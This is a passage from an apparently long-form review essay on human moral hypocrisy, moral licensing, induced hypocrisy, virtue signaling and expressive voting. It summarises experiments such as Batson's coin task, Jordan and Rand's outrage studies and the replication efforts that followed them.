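The third study is the most telling, because a woman who sincerely believed she meant to be fair should have been happy with a coin she couldn't fudge. Yet Batson's group found nearly the opposite in an unpublished experiment that Sie describes. Participants could flip the coin themselves or have the experimenter flip it. Of those who chose to use a coin, 80% had the experimenter flip it, which left them no chance to cheat. When poor performance on the dull task would bring mild electric shocks, that figure dropped to 25%, and half of all participants simply took the better task. Batson calls this "overpowered integrity", meaning that people set out to follow the principle but gave it up when following it became unpleasant.

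Some psychologists have suggested a third sequence of events, in which people flip the coin hoping to win and start making excuses only if they lose. A flip gives a woman an even chance of getting the raffle ticket with nothing to reproach herself for, which is more comfortable than just taking it.

Which account is right probably depends on the stakes, since people who accept a binding coin flip for a raffle ticket might refuse one for cash. The answer affects how we should read what they say. If a woman planned all along to ignore the coin if she lost, she never meant what she said about fairness. If she hoped to win, or her resolve gave way, she did mean it, and it would be wrong to call her a liar, even though she ends up with the raffle ticket either way.

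Sie, a philosopher, doubts that most participants did anything wrong. If two people kneel to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and spot an expensive bracelet at the same moment, it would be natural for them to toss a coin for it and awkward for one to grab it. But if one of them sees the bracelet before the other arrives, she is just lucky, and few people would say she has to offer the latecomer an even chance. Sie argues that Batson's participant is more like the person who arrived first, because she decides alone and will never meet the other person. By raising the subject of fairness, the experimenter gets her to endorse a principle that she doesn't live by and may have no obligation to live by. When she rates her choice a 4.4, she may mean only that it wasn't admirable.

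This is a good defense of people who took the raffle task without flipping a coin, but a weaker one of those who flipped. The woman who found the bracelet first didn't have to offer a coin toss, but if she offers one and loses, she should hand the bracelet over.

Sie's argument also points to an ambiguity in how researchers ask about values. She cites work by Tanner and Carlston, who found that people predict their own behavior better when they are asked separately what they would do in an ideal world and what they will actually do. Someone who is asked only one question may answer with the ideal, even if she knows quite well what she will do.

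All of these readings rely on small, narrow samples. The 1997 result that made the coin task famous comes from ten flips by female undergraduates. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a large, preregistered repeat of that task, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson and colleagues, 2024) retested a related 2007 finding that people forgive a selfish act more readily when a member of their own group commits it. It reports two online experiments with about 600 Americans each. FORRT's public register of replications lists the attempt as failed in its *Moral Hypocrisy* entry.

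Reminding people of a moral standard may not do much either. In a much-cited experiment, Nina Mazar and colleagues asked people to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then let them report how many puzzles they had solved. Those who recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who recalled books. Collins, in *Does a moral reminder decrease cheating?*, quotes a joint replication by 25 laboratories. In its main analysis, with 4,674 participants, the group given the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

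### Moral identity in private and in public

Some people presumably keep to their principles in private, and psychologists have tried to identify them with questionnaires. Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published the best-known one in 2002. Respondents read a list of nine traits, including caring, fair, generous, honest and kind, and picture a person who has them. Some questions then measure internalization, or how central those traits are to the respondent's sense of self. Others measure symbolization, or how much the respondent displays the traits through things like clothes, hobbies and group memberships.

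Internalization and symbolization can occur together. A woman may wear a badge for an animal charity because she cares about animals and also wants people to know it. In Aquino and Reed's studies, internalization predicted what people did, such as whether they gave food to a charity drive, more reliably than symbolization did, though symbolization should matter more when somebody is watching.

The dictator-game studies found a similar split using a general survey of values. People who highly valued conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others or breaking social expectations, were more likely to be hypocritical. Those who highly valued universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, were more likely to act as they said they would. The 2014 paper takes the link with conformity as a sign that hypocrites want to look good to others and aren't deceiving themselves. That seems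 too strong, since someone who cares about others' approval could easily deceive herself as well.

This method is somewhat circular, because researchers judge whether a person's moral identity is deep or just for show by asking them, and the answer is another value statement. Such answers aren't always informative. In Batson's experiments, questionnaires on personal moral responsibility failed to predict who would act morally, and Batson and colleagues found that this failure was not explained by participants who had won the coin flip honestly.

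### Whether good words excuse bad deeds

A value statement may also change what the speaker does next. If saying "I care about animals" makes her feel that she has done enough for them, she may eat more meat afterwards than if she had said nothing. Psychologists call this moral licensing.

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, started this line of research with three studies. In the first, some participants began by judging openly sexist claims, which gave them an opening to reject them, and these people then leaned more toward a man when asked about a job usually associated with men. In the second, participants who could first pick a woman or an African American for one job were more likely to reject a member of the same group for another. In the third, people who had established themselves as unprejudiced were more willing to voice a politically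 incorrect opinion, even to an audience that didn't know about their credentials. This suggests they had reassured themselves as well as other people.

There are two main explanations. On the "moral credits" account, good deeds work like deposits in a bank. A meat-eater who has signed a petition for hens feels entitled to a burger, even though she still considers eating it a lapse. On the "moral credentials" account, signing the petition changes how she interprets eating the burger. She takes her signature as proof that she isn't callous, so she concludes that she ate the burger only because she was hungry.

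The original effect was large. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports it as a Cohen's d of 0.87, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.87 standard deviations. At that size, the average person with credentials shows more bias than about 81% of people without them. When a large group of laboratories repeated the work, they got a d of 0.15, which lowers that figure to about 56%. An experiment needs about 22 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect, and about 700 per group for the second. Few studies in this field have come close to that size.

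In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second study with 932 Americans online. They found almost no effect when the choice involved ethnicity (d between 0.02 and 0.08). When it involved gender, people who had already had the opportunity to hire a woman later expressed *less* apparent prejudice than those who hadn't (d between −0.50 and −0.38).

Pooling the published studies doesn't settle how large the moral licensing effect is, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at 0.31, and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct for this bias in a similar collection of studies and got −0.05 and 0.18. They suspect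 that the first figure is too low and the second too high. Ferguson and colleagues add that the early reviews covered only experiments whose researchers had predicted licensing, which left out many equally good tests that were less likely to find it.

Picking studies to replicate at random avoids some of these problems. In *Moral Licensing*, a conference presentation, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) randomly selected experiments that they could run online and repeated them with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, which gave them 25 findings to compare. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original results but in only two of the new ones (8%), one of which was marginally significant. The opposite pattern, in which good behavior led to more good behavior, appeared in 20% of the new results, and the other 72% showed no clear effect. The presenters calculated that the typical original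 study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found.

One set of experiments comes especially close to testing value statements. Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) asked people to write a story about themselves using words such as "fair" and "generous", and found that they then gave less to charity than a control group. Aquino and colleagues (2009) used the same exercise and found that it made people more helpful. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried it again and found no effect. These results are too inconsistent to justify assuming that someone who talks about her values is about to excuse herself from acting on them.

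### Licensing with an audience

Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation for the failed replications. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether anyone could see what the participants did. Licensing was much stronger when participants were observed (0.65) than when they weren't (0.13). After correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 and roughly zero. Rotella and colleagues think a good reputation takes less effort to keep than to earn, so people who have made a good impression can relax a little. Participants in online experiments, like those Donnelly's team ran, are usually unobserved.

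If they are right, a meat-eater who has just told a dinner party how much she cares about animals might order steak more readily than if she had said nothing, while writing the same thing in her diary would make no difference on average. But the evidence for observed licensing comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and the margin of error on the corrected estimate runs from 0 to 0.79. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Monin and Miller's third study, in which the audience didn't know the speaker's credentials.

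Private statements may still affect some people even if their average effect is zero. Self-signaling can push people either way, depending on how sure they are of their identity, and the opposite effects could cancel out. The results of the unobserved experiments do vary more than chance would explain.

Rotella and colleagues also found that licensing was no stronger when the second act was morally ambiguous. This counts somewhat against the credentials account, because a reputation for caring should help most with acts that observers could interpret as either moral or immoral.

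### Confronting people with their own failures

A different procedure uses value statements to improve behavior. In 1991 Elliot Aronson, Carrie Fried and Jeff Stone asked students to make a speech urging other people to use condoms, and then to recall times they had not used them themselves. The researchers expected that people who noticed they hadn't followed their own advice would feel uncomfortable and change their behavior to match their words. In a follow-up published in 1994, Stone and colleagues offered condoms for sale after the session. Students who had made the speech and recalled their failures were more likely to buy condoms than students in the comparison groups.

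Researchers call this procedure hypocrisy induction and have since used it for causes such as donations to homeless people. *I know what I have to do, but...* describes a version about speed limits that seemed to work better when participants also received feedback that threatened their self-image.

In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies and concluded that the procedure improves both intentions and behavior. Across 19 studies with 1,127 participants, the effect on intentions was a correlation of 0.35, or a d of about 0.75. That is far bigger than recent estimates of the average licensing effect, but only somewhat bigger than the licensing effect Rotella and colleagues found when somebody was watching. The effect on behavior is better evidence than the effect on intentions, because an intention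 is only another statement, and someone who has just admitted to falling short has an obvious reason to promise improvement. Research on induced hypocrisy also hasn't had an audit like Donnelly's, so publication bias may have inflated these figures too.

It isn't clear that the speech matters. Priolo and colleagues found that just recalling failures could improve behavior. Ferguson and colleagues found, across 132 results, that doing or recalling something bad led people to do more good afterwards (effect size 0.27). But across 35 hypocrisy studies, the procedure had a moderate effect when the first step brought the standard strongly to mind, and little or none when it did so only weakly. Perhaps a person has to have the standard clearly in mind, whether or not she states it herself. That would fit Batson's finding that a mirror improved behavior only when the experimenter had already mentioned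 fairness.

It is also unclear whether discomfort drives the change, because too few studies have measured discomfort. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, which reports five studies with 774 participants, suggests that people respond to the gap between their behavior and what society expects. The effect was stronger in people who believed more strongly in the norm. If people do respond to this gap, getting the meat-eater to list her recent dinners might do little in a community where nobody objects to eating meat, however sincerely she says she cares about animals.

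### What decides which way people go

Hypocrisy induction and moral licensing experiments can both start with someone affirming a value. In hypocrisy induction she then thinks about her failures, while in most licensing experiments she is left thinking about how well she has done. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, suggest that people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how an act connects to their values, and to slack off when they think concretely about what they have already done. Saying "I'm someone who cares about animals" should therefore encourage more good behavior than saying "I've had two meatless days this week", even though the second is a better record of conduct.

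Whether a good deed leads to licensing may also depend on its cost. Gneezy and colleagues found in 2012 that a good deed that cost people nothing led to licensing, while a costly one led to more good deeds. This fits the self-signaling model, and it would mean that bare value statements lead to licensing. But claims about when licensing occurs come largely from small studies of the kind that have replicated badly. For example, one proposal was that recent good deeds lead to licensing, but when Rotella and Barclay (2020) retested the effect of recalling one, people who did so gave more to charity.

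The broadest comparison, by Ferguson and colleagues, covers 217 results from 31,242 participants. After behaving well, people reliably did more bad things, such as cheating (effect size 0.25), but they didn't reliably do fewer good things. Good behavior reliably led to more good behavior only in "foot-in-the-door" studies, where someone agrees to a small request and then gets a larger one (effect size 0.44). In one of these, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The meat-eater who says she cares is thus more likely to follow through if she says it in response to a friend's request.

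Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022), in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, compared praise with confrontation. About 220 people read a text on why individuals should cut their carbon emissions. One group then recalled how often in the past month they had failed to do six green things, such as avoiding meat. A second group recalled how often they had done them, and a third recalled nothing. Those who recalled their successes were more inclined to say they had already done enough. Those who recalled their failures felt worse, but they didn't plan to do more than the third group and were more likely than that group to say that changing their habits was unnecessary.

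## Experiments on reputation and virtue signaling

Research on licensing and induced hypocrisy concerns how stating a value affects the speaker. Experimenters can also study how it helps her reputation. They add or remove an audience, or give her a better way to prove herself, and see whether she still speaks up. Most of these experiments are about condemnation. People don't often announce that they are kind, but they readily call someone else cruel, and listeners draw conclusions about them when they do.

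### Punishing a stranger to look trustworthy

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, asked why people will sacrifice something to punish a wrong that didn't affect them. They proposed that punishing is a costly signal because trustworthy people lose less by it on balance. Someone who benefits from being trustworthy, perhaps because her neighbors return favors, also gains more from deterring selfishness, since the victim may return that favor too. She also tends to have more friends, who can protect her if the culprit retaliates.

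Their model predicts that punishing will be a much weaker signal once people can show their character more directly. Suppose half of all people are trustworthy, and 40% of trustworthy people punish a selfish act, compared with 10% of the rest. Someone who punishes is then 80% likely to be trustworthy. Suppose everyone can also help a stranger, and 90% of trustworthy people and 30% of the rest do so. If helping and punishing are unrelated within each group, someone who punishes but doesn't help is only 36% likely to be trustworthy, while someone who helps but doesn't punish is 67% likely to be.

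Jordan's team tested this with about 1,200 pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first stage, one player decided whether to share money with a stranger, and a bystander could pay to fine her if she kept it all. In the second stage, a new player decided how much money to send the bystander, depending on what the bystander had done. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the bystander chose how much to give back. The amount sent measured trust, and the amount returned measured trustworthiness. In the first stage, some participants could only punish, some could only help (by sharing money themselves), and others could do both, with different players for each.

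| | Could only punish | Could do both | Could only help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points | – |
| Extra returned by punishers | 8 points | −0.3 points | – |
| Share who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra sent to helpers | – | 37 points | 39 points |
| Extra returned by helpers | – | 22 points | 25 points |

(The points are percentage points, compared with people who didn't punish or didn't help.)

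When punishing was the only option, punishers were more trustworthy than other people, and the players choosing how much to send expected them to be. When helping was also possible, fewer people punished, and those who did returned no more than anyone else. The senders still trusted punishers slightly more, which the amounts returned didn't justify. Having the option to punish didn't change how many people helped or how well helping indicated trustworthiness.

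In a second experiment, Jordan and colleagues tested whether people send money to punishers out of fear. They replaced the trust game with an ultimatum game, in which the punisher could retaliate against a low offer by rejecting it. Players offered punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 points more in the trust game. They apparently took punishment as a sign of good character much more than of toughness.

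The experiments didn't vary how much trustworthy and untrustworthy people lost by punishing, so they don't directly test the explanation for why the signal is honest. Participants brought their own habits from everyday life. The bystanders also gave up real money to punish, while someone who condemns a colleague over lunch may give up nothing. But the result about helping has an obvious application to talk. If a woman has just turned down a shift at the animal shelter, her colleagues shouldn't learn much about her from her fury at a man who kicked his dog.

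### Outrage without an audience

People condemn others even when they are anonymous and have no reputation to protect. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, suggest that they do so out of a habit of protecting their reputations. Other people usually do find out what we do, and checking whether they will takes effort, so many of us act by default as if someone is watching.

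Jordan and Rand give the example of an office worker who misses her colleagues' collection for a homeless charity because she is in a meeting. Later, a well-off colleague says he never helps homeless people because they are lazy. She has more reason to tell him off in front of the others than if she had been there to donate. They predict that missing the collection will also make her angrier at a stranger who insults a homeless man in the street, even though nobody from work will know how she reacts.

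They tested this in seven anonymous experiments with 8,440 people. Participants read about a player who had 30 cents and could give half to someone else, then rated their outrage if she kept it all. About half the participants also had 30 cents of their own to share or keep. Average outrage was 35.2 out of 100 among those who had no chance to share and 30.2 among those who did. In four experiments with 6,076 people, participants could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish player. Of those with no chance to share, 32% did so, compared with 27% of those who had one.

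These effects are small, with a difference in outrage of about a sixth of a standard deviation. But the selfish act was the same in both groups, so the difference can't come from how bad it was. It also can't come from people doing less of one thing whenever they have two things to do, since participants were no less likely to share when they could also express outrage or punish.

Some participants may have misunderstood the setup. In one experiment, only 58% correctly answered that other players couldn't affect their pay, although Jordan and Rand think their question may have suggested that other players could. With a better question, 83% got it right. In both cases, the effect on outrage remained when they excluded everyone who answered wrongly.

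Embarrassment is a better alternative explanation. A woman who has just kept her own 30 cents may sympathize with someone else who did the same, or feel hypocritical about condemning that person. To check, Jordan and Rand invited people from one experiment back about two weeks later and gave everyone a chance to share. They used this choice to estimate who would have shared the first time. The earlier chance to share had reduced anger even among people who shared in the follow-up. Embarrassment can't easily explain that. But the reduction was more than twice as large among those who didn't share, so embarrassment probably accounts for part of the original result.

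It is also unclear whose opinion participants had in mind. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how much they had cared about looking like a good person, they gave an average of 3.4 for looking good to themselves, 2.9 to other people and 2.7 to the experimenters. Jordan and Rand accept that some of what they found could be self-signaling. In some experiments, they also asked participants how much punishing would help their reputation if others saw it, and the answers statistically accounted for 61% of the effect on outrage. However, participants had already rated their outrage, so their anger may have influenced these answers.

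The best evidence for a habit comes from comparing people who think more and less carefully. A careful thinker should notice that nobody is watching and stop worrying about her reputation. As predicted, the chance to share had less effect on anonymous punishment among more deliberative participants. This difference disappeared when other players could see and respond to the punishment. The pattern didn't appear for ratings of outrage, so the evidence for a habit is weaker for words than for payments. Ratings may differ because they are free, which leaves careful people with no reason to hold back.

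Jordan and Rand can't say whether the chance to share made people feel less angry or only less inclined to express anger. Among participants who could both share money and express outrage, those who shared their own money rated their outrage at 37.8, and those who kept it rated theirs at 12.8. So a listener who took anonymous outrage as a sign of generosity would usually have been right, even though reputation seems to have influenced how much outrage people expressed.

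### Hypocrites who admit it

The people who kept their money and were outraged anyway are hypocrites in the everyday sense, and most of us dislike hypocrites more than people who do the same thing without condemning it. This is a little odd, because the hypocrite at least supports the right standard. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, a 2017 paper by Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand, proposes that we dislike hypocrites because their condemnation falsely signals that they behave well, which gets them credit they don't deserve.

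The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the paper's five online studies. In the first, 619 people read about situations such as a runner taking performance-enhancing drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the behavior, but only if they had no information about her own conduct. In the second study, condemning a bad act improved a character's reputation more than saying that she didn't do it. If that holds generally, a woman who tells dinner guests that factory farming is wrong will impress them more than one who says she never buys factory-farmed meat, though only the second has said anything about her own conduct.

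The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Participants read, for example, about Becky, who hears that an acquaintance downloads music illegally. In one version she calls this morally wrong, in another she says she doesn't do it herself, and in a third the story gives no reply from her. She then goes home and downloads some music. On a scale where higher is more favorable, the 451 participants rated the hypocrites 32 on average, the liars 36 and those who had said nothing 45. In a later repeat of the study with 338 people, both hypocrites and liars were rated much lower than people who had said nothing, but the gap between hypocrites and liars was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The repeat was too small to rule out a gap of the original size, so it is still uncertain whether people dislike hypocrites more than liars.

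The fourth study is the most relevant to statements of aspiration. It included characters who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. In the fifth study, participants did not forgive a hypocrite who confessed to a different but equally serious wrong. This suggests that confession works by correcting the false impression the condemnation gave, rather than by making the person seem modest.

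On this evidence, our meat-eater can say "I think eating animals is wrong, and I still do it" without her friends thinking worse of her than of other meat-eaters. If she leaves out the second half, she risks looking like a fraud when they see her order steak.

She might also lower her standard to match her behavior, but listeners may penalize that too. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, on how listeners judge people who say things like "It is sometimes okay to lie" and behave accordingly. Listeners penalized this flexible stance, and the paper argues that it can hurt a speaker's reputation more than hypocrisy does, which would make it safer to preach strict honesty and sometimes lie. This doesn't contradict the fourth study, because an honest hypocrite admits to breaking a rule but still endorses it, while someone who says lying is sometimes fine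 endorses a weaker rule. If listeners reward strict rules in general, people will tend to state stricter values than they live by, and many will do so without intending to mislead anyone.

Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, in *Being good to look good*, found that among people who wanted a good reputation, those who described themselves as more moral judged others more harshly than they judged themselves. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, published in 2025, links blaming others for what one does oneself to a weaker motivation to benefit other people. Both findings are correlational, but they complicate Jordan and Rand's finding that more outraged people were, on average, more generous. Condemnation may be good evidence about a stranger's character, but less so if that person badly wants to be admired.

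### Practicing what one preaches

A speaker can make her words more credible by acting on them when doing so requires some sacrifice. Researchers who study how beliefs spread call such acts credibility-enhancing displays, and they expect people to look at what a speaker does before deciding whether to follow her.

Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018) tested this with solar panels in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* ("non-normative" here means rare or unpopular). Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing good by doing right* describes the setting, a campaign that the nonprofit SmartPower ran in 58 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. Local volunteers encouraged their neighbors to install panels, and about a third of the volunteers signed up for panels themselves. Those volunteers recruited nearly 63% more households than the others. A manuscript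 version of the study gives 38% more in 56 towns, so the size of the difference probably depends on choices in the analysis.

However, the volunteers were not randomly assigned to install panels, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic, better informed or better at talking to people. To address this, Bollinger and colleagues ran three preregistered survey experiments with 1,805 people, randomly assigning which kind of advocate each participant read about, and found the same effect. It worked through what participants thought the advocate believed about solar panels. The effect also appeared for four other rare behaviors.

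This suggests that in a town of meat-eaters, an advocate of vegetarianism who orders the lentils will persuade more people than one who only praises them. The effect may not hold where the behavior is already common, as with brushing teeth, which most people believe their dentist recommends without seeing her do it.

People can also act partly for show. Carattini et al. (2022) ran Facebook ads for peer-to-peer solar, in which households share solar power. Participation is normally invisible to neighbors, but some of the ads mentioned "green reports" that would let other people see it, and those ads drew up to 30% more interest. Interest in an ad falls well short of a purchase, but the result shows that the wish to be seen affects actions, or at least plans to act, as well as talk. Installing panels is still better evidence of belief than praising them, because it is a bigger sacrifice for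 a skeptic than for a believer.

### Grandstanding and its defenders

Outside the laboratory, people accuse each other of virtue signaling mostly over public moral talk, much of it online. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke gave the accusation a more careful form with their concept of moral grandstanding, the use of moral talk for self-promotion. In their account, a grandstander wants other people to think she is morally impressive and speaks largely for that reason, though she may believe what she says and it may be true.

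Tosi and Warmke think grandstanding damages public debate. Grandstanders pile onto a target others have already criticized, and they make increasingly extreme claims because moderate ones wouldn't stand out. Eventually the audience becomes cynical about all moral talk, including talk meant to solve a problem.

The psychologist Joshua Grubbs, with Tosi, Warmke and others, measured the motive for grandstanding in surveys of American students and adults published in 2019. They asked people why they share their moral and political beliefs. Some questions were about prestige, such as wanting to inspire others, and some were about dominance, such as wanting to make opponents feel bad. People who scored higher on grandstanding also reported more moral and political conflict in their lives.

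Grandstanders have an obvious reason to deny their motives in a survey, because admitting that you speak up to be admired makes people admire you less. The survey may therefore identify people who are candid about wanting status and miss those who hide it. The prestige questions may also count people who don't want status, since someone who hopes to inspire others to help animals may care only about the animals. People may also not know their own motives. Jordan and colleagues point out that punishers needn't be trying to signal anything, and may simply be angry. If so, asking them about reputation won't reveal its influence. The link with conflict is also hard to interpret, because combative people might both get into more arguments and answer the dominance questions more frankly.

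In "Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous", Neil Levy defends virtue signaling on the grounds that it gives listeners evidence about what is right. If many people confidently condemn something, that is some reason to think it is wrong, much as agreement among several doctors is a reason to trust a diagnosis. Someone who joins in after many others have condemned it may therefore still be adding useful evidence.

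Levy's argument depends on people reaching their judgments at least partly on their own. If nine doctors copy a tenth doctor's notes, the ten of them provide only one opinion. Similarly, when people speak up because silence would look bad, as in the pooling example from the signaling model, the hundredth person to agree adds very little evidence. Using moral agreement as evidence therefore requires estimating how many of the speakers would have said the same thing without hearing the others, which is hard to tell from a comment thread.

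Evan Westra's defense, in "Virtue Signaling and Moral Progress", depends less on independence. He argues that public moral talk changes what people expect others to approve of, and that these expectations help new norms take hold even when argument alone hasn't convinced people. Suppose most of an office starts saying that battery cages are cruel. The person who orders eggs for the canteen now expects complaints if she buys cheap eggs from caged hens, so she stops buying them. The hens benefit even if half of her colleagues were only trying to look good.

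The solar research only partly supports Westra. Advocates were more persuasive when people thought the advocates believed what they said, so a campaign that everyone recognizes as posturing shouldn't convince many people that solar panels are a good idea. It could still convince them that their neighbors will approve of panels, which may be enough for someone who mainly wants approval. The effect would last only as long as the approval did.

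Skeptic's *The Good Side of Virtue Signaling* uses Jordan and Rand's experiments to defend signaling more broadly, comparing moral life without it to birds without chirping. If people signal even in anonymous experiments, shaming them is unlikely to make them stop. But showing that signaling comes naturally doesn't answer Tosi and Warmke's complaint, which is about how much of it there is and how extreme it gets.

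### Caring who hears

Much moral talk is an attempt to change what other people do, so we should expect even sincere speakers to do more of it when someone is listening. Someone who cares deeply about animals has little reason to denounce battery cages in an empty room. So if people condemn less without an audience, that doesn't show that the extra condemnation they voice in front of one is fake.

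The experiments on punishment partly avoid this problem because they keep the audience and change only whether participants can also help. The share who punished fell from 41% to 30% when participants could also help. If the chance to help didn't make anyone more likely to punish, then roughly a quarter of the punishers would have kept their money had they been able to help. We can't tell from the data which punishers these were, and even they may have been truly angry at the selfish player but needed an extra reason to pay to punish.

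A display put on for an audience can also be truthful. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) examines people who cooperate without first working out whether it is worth it, like a friend who agrees to help you move before asking how many flights of stairs there are. In two experiments, participants did this more often when others could see how they decided, and those who did it were more trustworthy than those who calculated first.

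A speaker with no audience may still express a value to support her opinion of herself. Bollinger, Gillingham and Kirkpatrick, in *Self- and Social Signaling*, use solar panels in California to separate this motive from the wish to impress others. Panels would be visible to the neighbors on some houses but not others, for reasons unrelated to the owner's values. A household that wants to impress the neighbors gains less from panels they can't see, but one that wants to feel green gains just as much.

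Showing that someone is insincere requires evidence of what she believed when she spoke, and changing the audience doesn't provide it. Batson's coin task comes closer, but even the people who ignored the coin may have meant to be fair when they flipped it. If the meat-eater condemns battery cages at work and never mentions them at home, we can infer that she cares who is listening. She may want to impress her colleagues or have given up on persuading her husband.

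## Votes, party-loyal survey answers and group pressure

In a large election with a secret ballot, nobody sees how a person votes, and one vote is very unlikely to change the result. If people ever state a value just for the satisfaction of supporting it, we would expect them to do it there. Under the model of expressive choice, generous votes should become more common as a single vote becomes less likely to decide the result, because voting generously then costs less on average. Economists have tested this since the early 1990s by having people vote on whether to give away real money.

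### Elections with money at stake

Carter and Guerette (1992) ran the first test of the theory of expressive voting in *An Experimental Study of Expressive Voting*. People chose between cash for themselves and a donation on their behalf, and the experimenters varied the probability that the choice would count. Carter and Guerette reported weak support for the theory, but Tyran and Wagner (2016), who sorted nine such experiments by result in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, listed this one among those that found no support.

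Fischer (1996), in *A further experimental study of expressive voting*, asked a class of 82 students to choose between money and charity under several rules. Each time, one student drawn at random would get 200 Australian dollars, to keep or to give away. Under one rule, the student's own earlier choice was binding. Each student had a 1 in 82 chance of being drawn, so choosing the charity cost about $2.40 on average. Under another rule, the other voters in the student's group decided for her, so choosing the charity was free.

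Sixty-two of the 82 students made the same choice under every rule. Among the other 20, whether a choice could affect the outcome made a significant difference, and Fischer saw this as clear evidence that expressive voting exists. Tyran and Wagner call the evidence weak because the difference isn't significant across the whole class. Both descriptions are defensible. It is reasonable to set aside the 62, because their choices don't show which way the rules pushed people, but at most a quarter of the class responded to the price. The test was also mild, since it mostly compared a price of about $2 with no price.

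Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, also measured what voters expected. His 220 participants each got about $10 and voted, in electorates of 10 or 30, on whether to give everyone's money to charity. If the proposal needs half the votes, a voter can safely vote yes when she expects almost nobody to approve, because it will fail, or almost everyone to approve, because she will lose her $10 anyway. Only a voter who expects a close result has much to lose by voting yes, so the theory predicts many yes votes at both extremes and few in the middle.

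Tyran found that people were more likely to vote yes when they expected more yes votes from others. Selfishness doesn't explain this either, because a selfish voter should vote no whatever she expects others to do. In a 2002 working paper with the same title, Tyran concluded that expressive voting was common, even though it didn't depend on cost in the way the theory predicts.

Perhaps voters like to be on the winning side, which researchers call bandwagon voting. Or perhaps people who want to give assume that others are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *Bandwagon voting or false-consensus effect in voting experiments*, which repeated Tyran's experiment with some new conditions, points out that his result fits both explanations. Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert told 418 participants how earlier groups had voted. Tyran and Wagner report that participants gave more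 support to charities that were popular with other people. False consensus can't easily explain that, although a charity's popularity may also have convinced participants that it did good work. Participants also voted for donations more often when they thought they were unlikely to decide the result, an effect Tyran had looked for and not found.

The other clearly supportive experiment is by Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009), with 104 participants. Voters chose between an option that paid them more and one that was fairer and produced more money overall. Voting for either option cost a fee, but they could abstain. The experimenters picked one voter at random and carried out her choice for the whole group, so each voter knew the exact chance that her own choice would decide the outcome, which ranged from 9% to 100%. As that chance fell, selfish votes became rarer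 and fair votes more common, though fair votes were still fewer than half of those cast.

Abstention complicates this result. Suppose the selfish option is worth an extra $5 to a voter and voting costs 50 cents. If she has a 50% chance of deciding the outcome, a selfish vote gains her $2.50 on average, so she votes. If she has a 9% chance, it gains her only 45 cents, so she abstains. The fair option's share of the votes then rises without anyone becoming more generous. Tyran and Wagner note that selfish votes changed more steeply than fair ones, as expected if some selfish voters abstained. But fair votes also increased, which abstention by selfish voters can't explain.

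Moses Shayo and Alon Harel took more care than most to rule out careless voting as an explanation. When a vote hardly matters, people have little reason to concentrate, so careless votes could look like generous ones. Shayo and Harel gave groups of six people $50 to divide, and offered an equal split, an unequal split and a third option that paid the deciding voter no more and left the others worse off. Only a careless or spiteful voter would pick the third option, so votes for it help estimate how common carelessness was. Among voters with money at stake, 29% chose the equal split when they had a 24% chance of deciding the vote, and 40% did when they had a 0.01% chance. With 360 participants, that difference is only weakly significant.

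When a vote had only a 0.01% chance of deciding the outcome, 60% of voters still didn't choose the equal split, which is a problem for the theory. Even if a voter had $20 at stake, an equal vote would have cost her a fifth of a cent on average. Either most of these people got no satisfaction from voting for equality, or they voted as though their votes would count. Each group also included two observers with no money at stake, and between 75% and 100% of them chose the equal split. Having money at stake evidently mattered far more than the chance of deciding the outcome, even when the stake was worth almost nothing on average.

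Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad ran a similar experiment with 459 people and found no effect of the chance that a choice would count. About half of all choices were for sharing the money equally, however likely the choice was to count. People's political ideology predicted their choices to some extent, but no better when a vote was unlikely to matter. It should have predicted those votes better if voters use unimportant votes to express their ideology.

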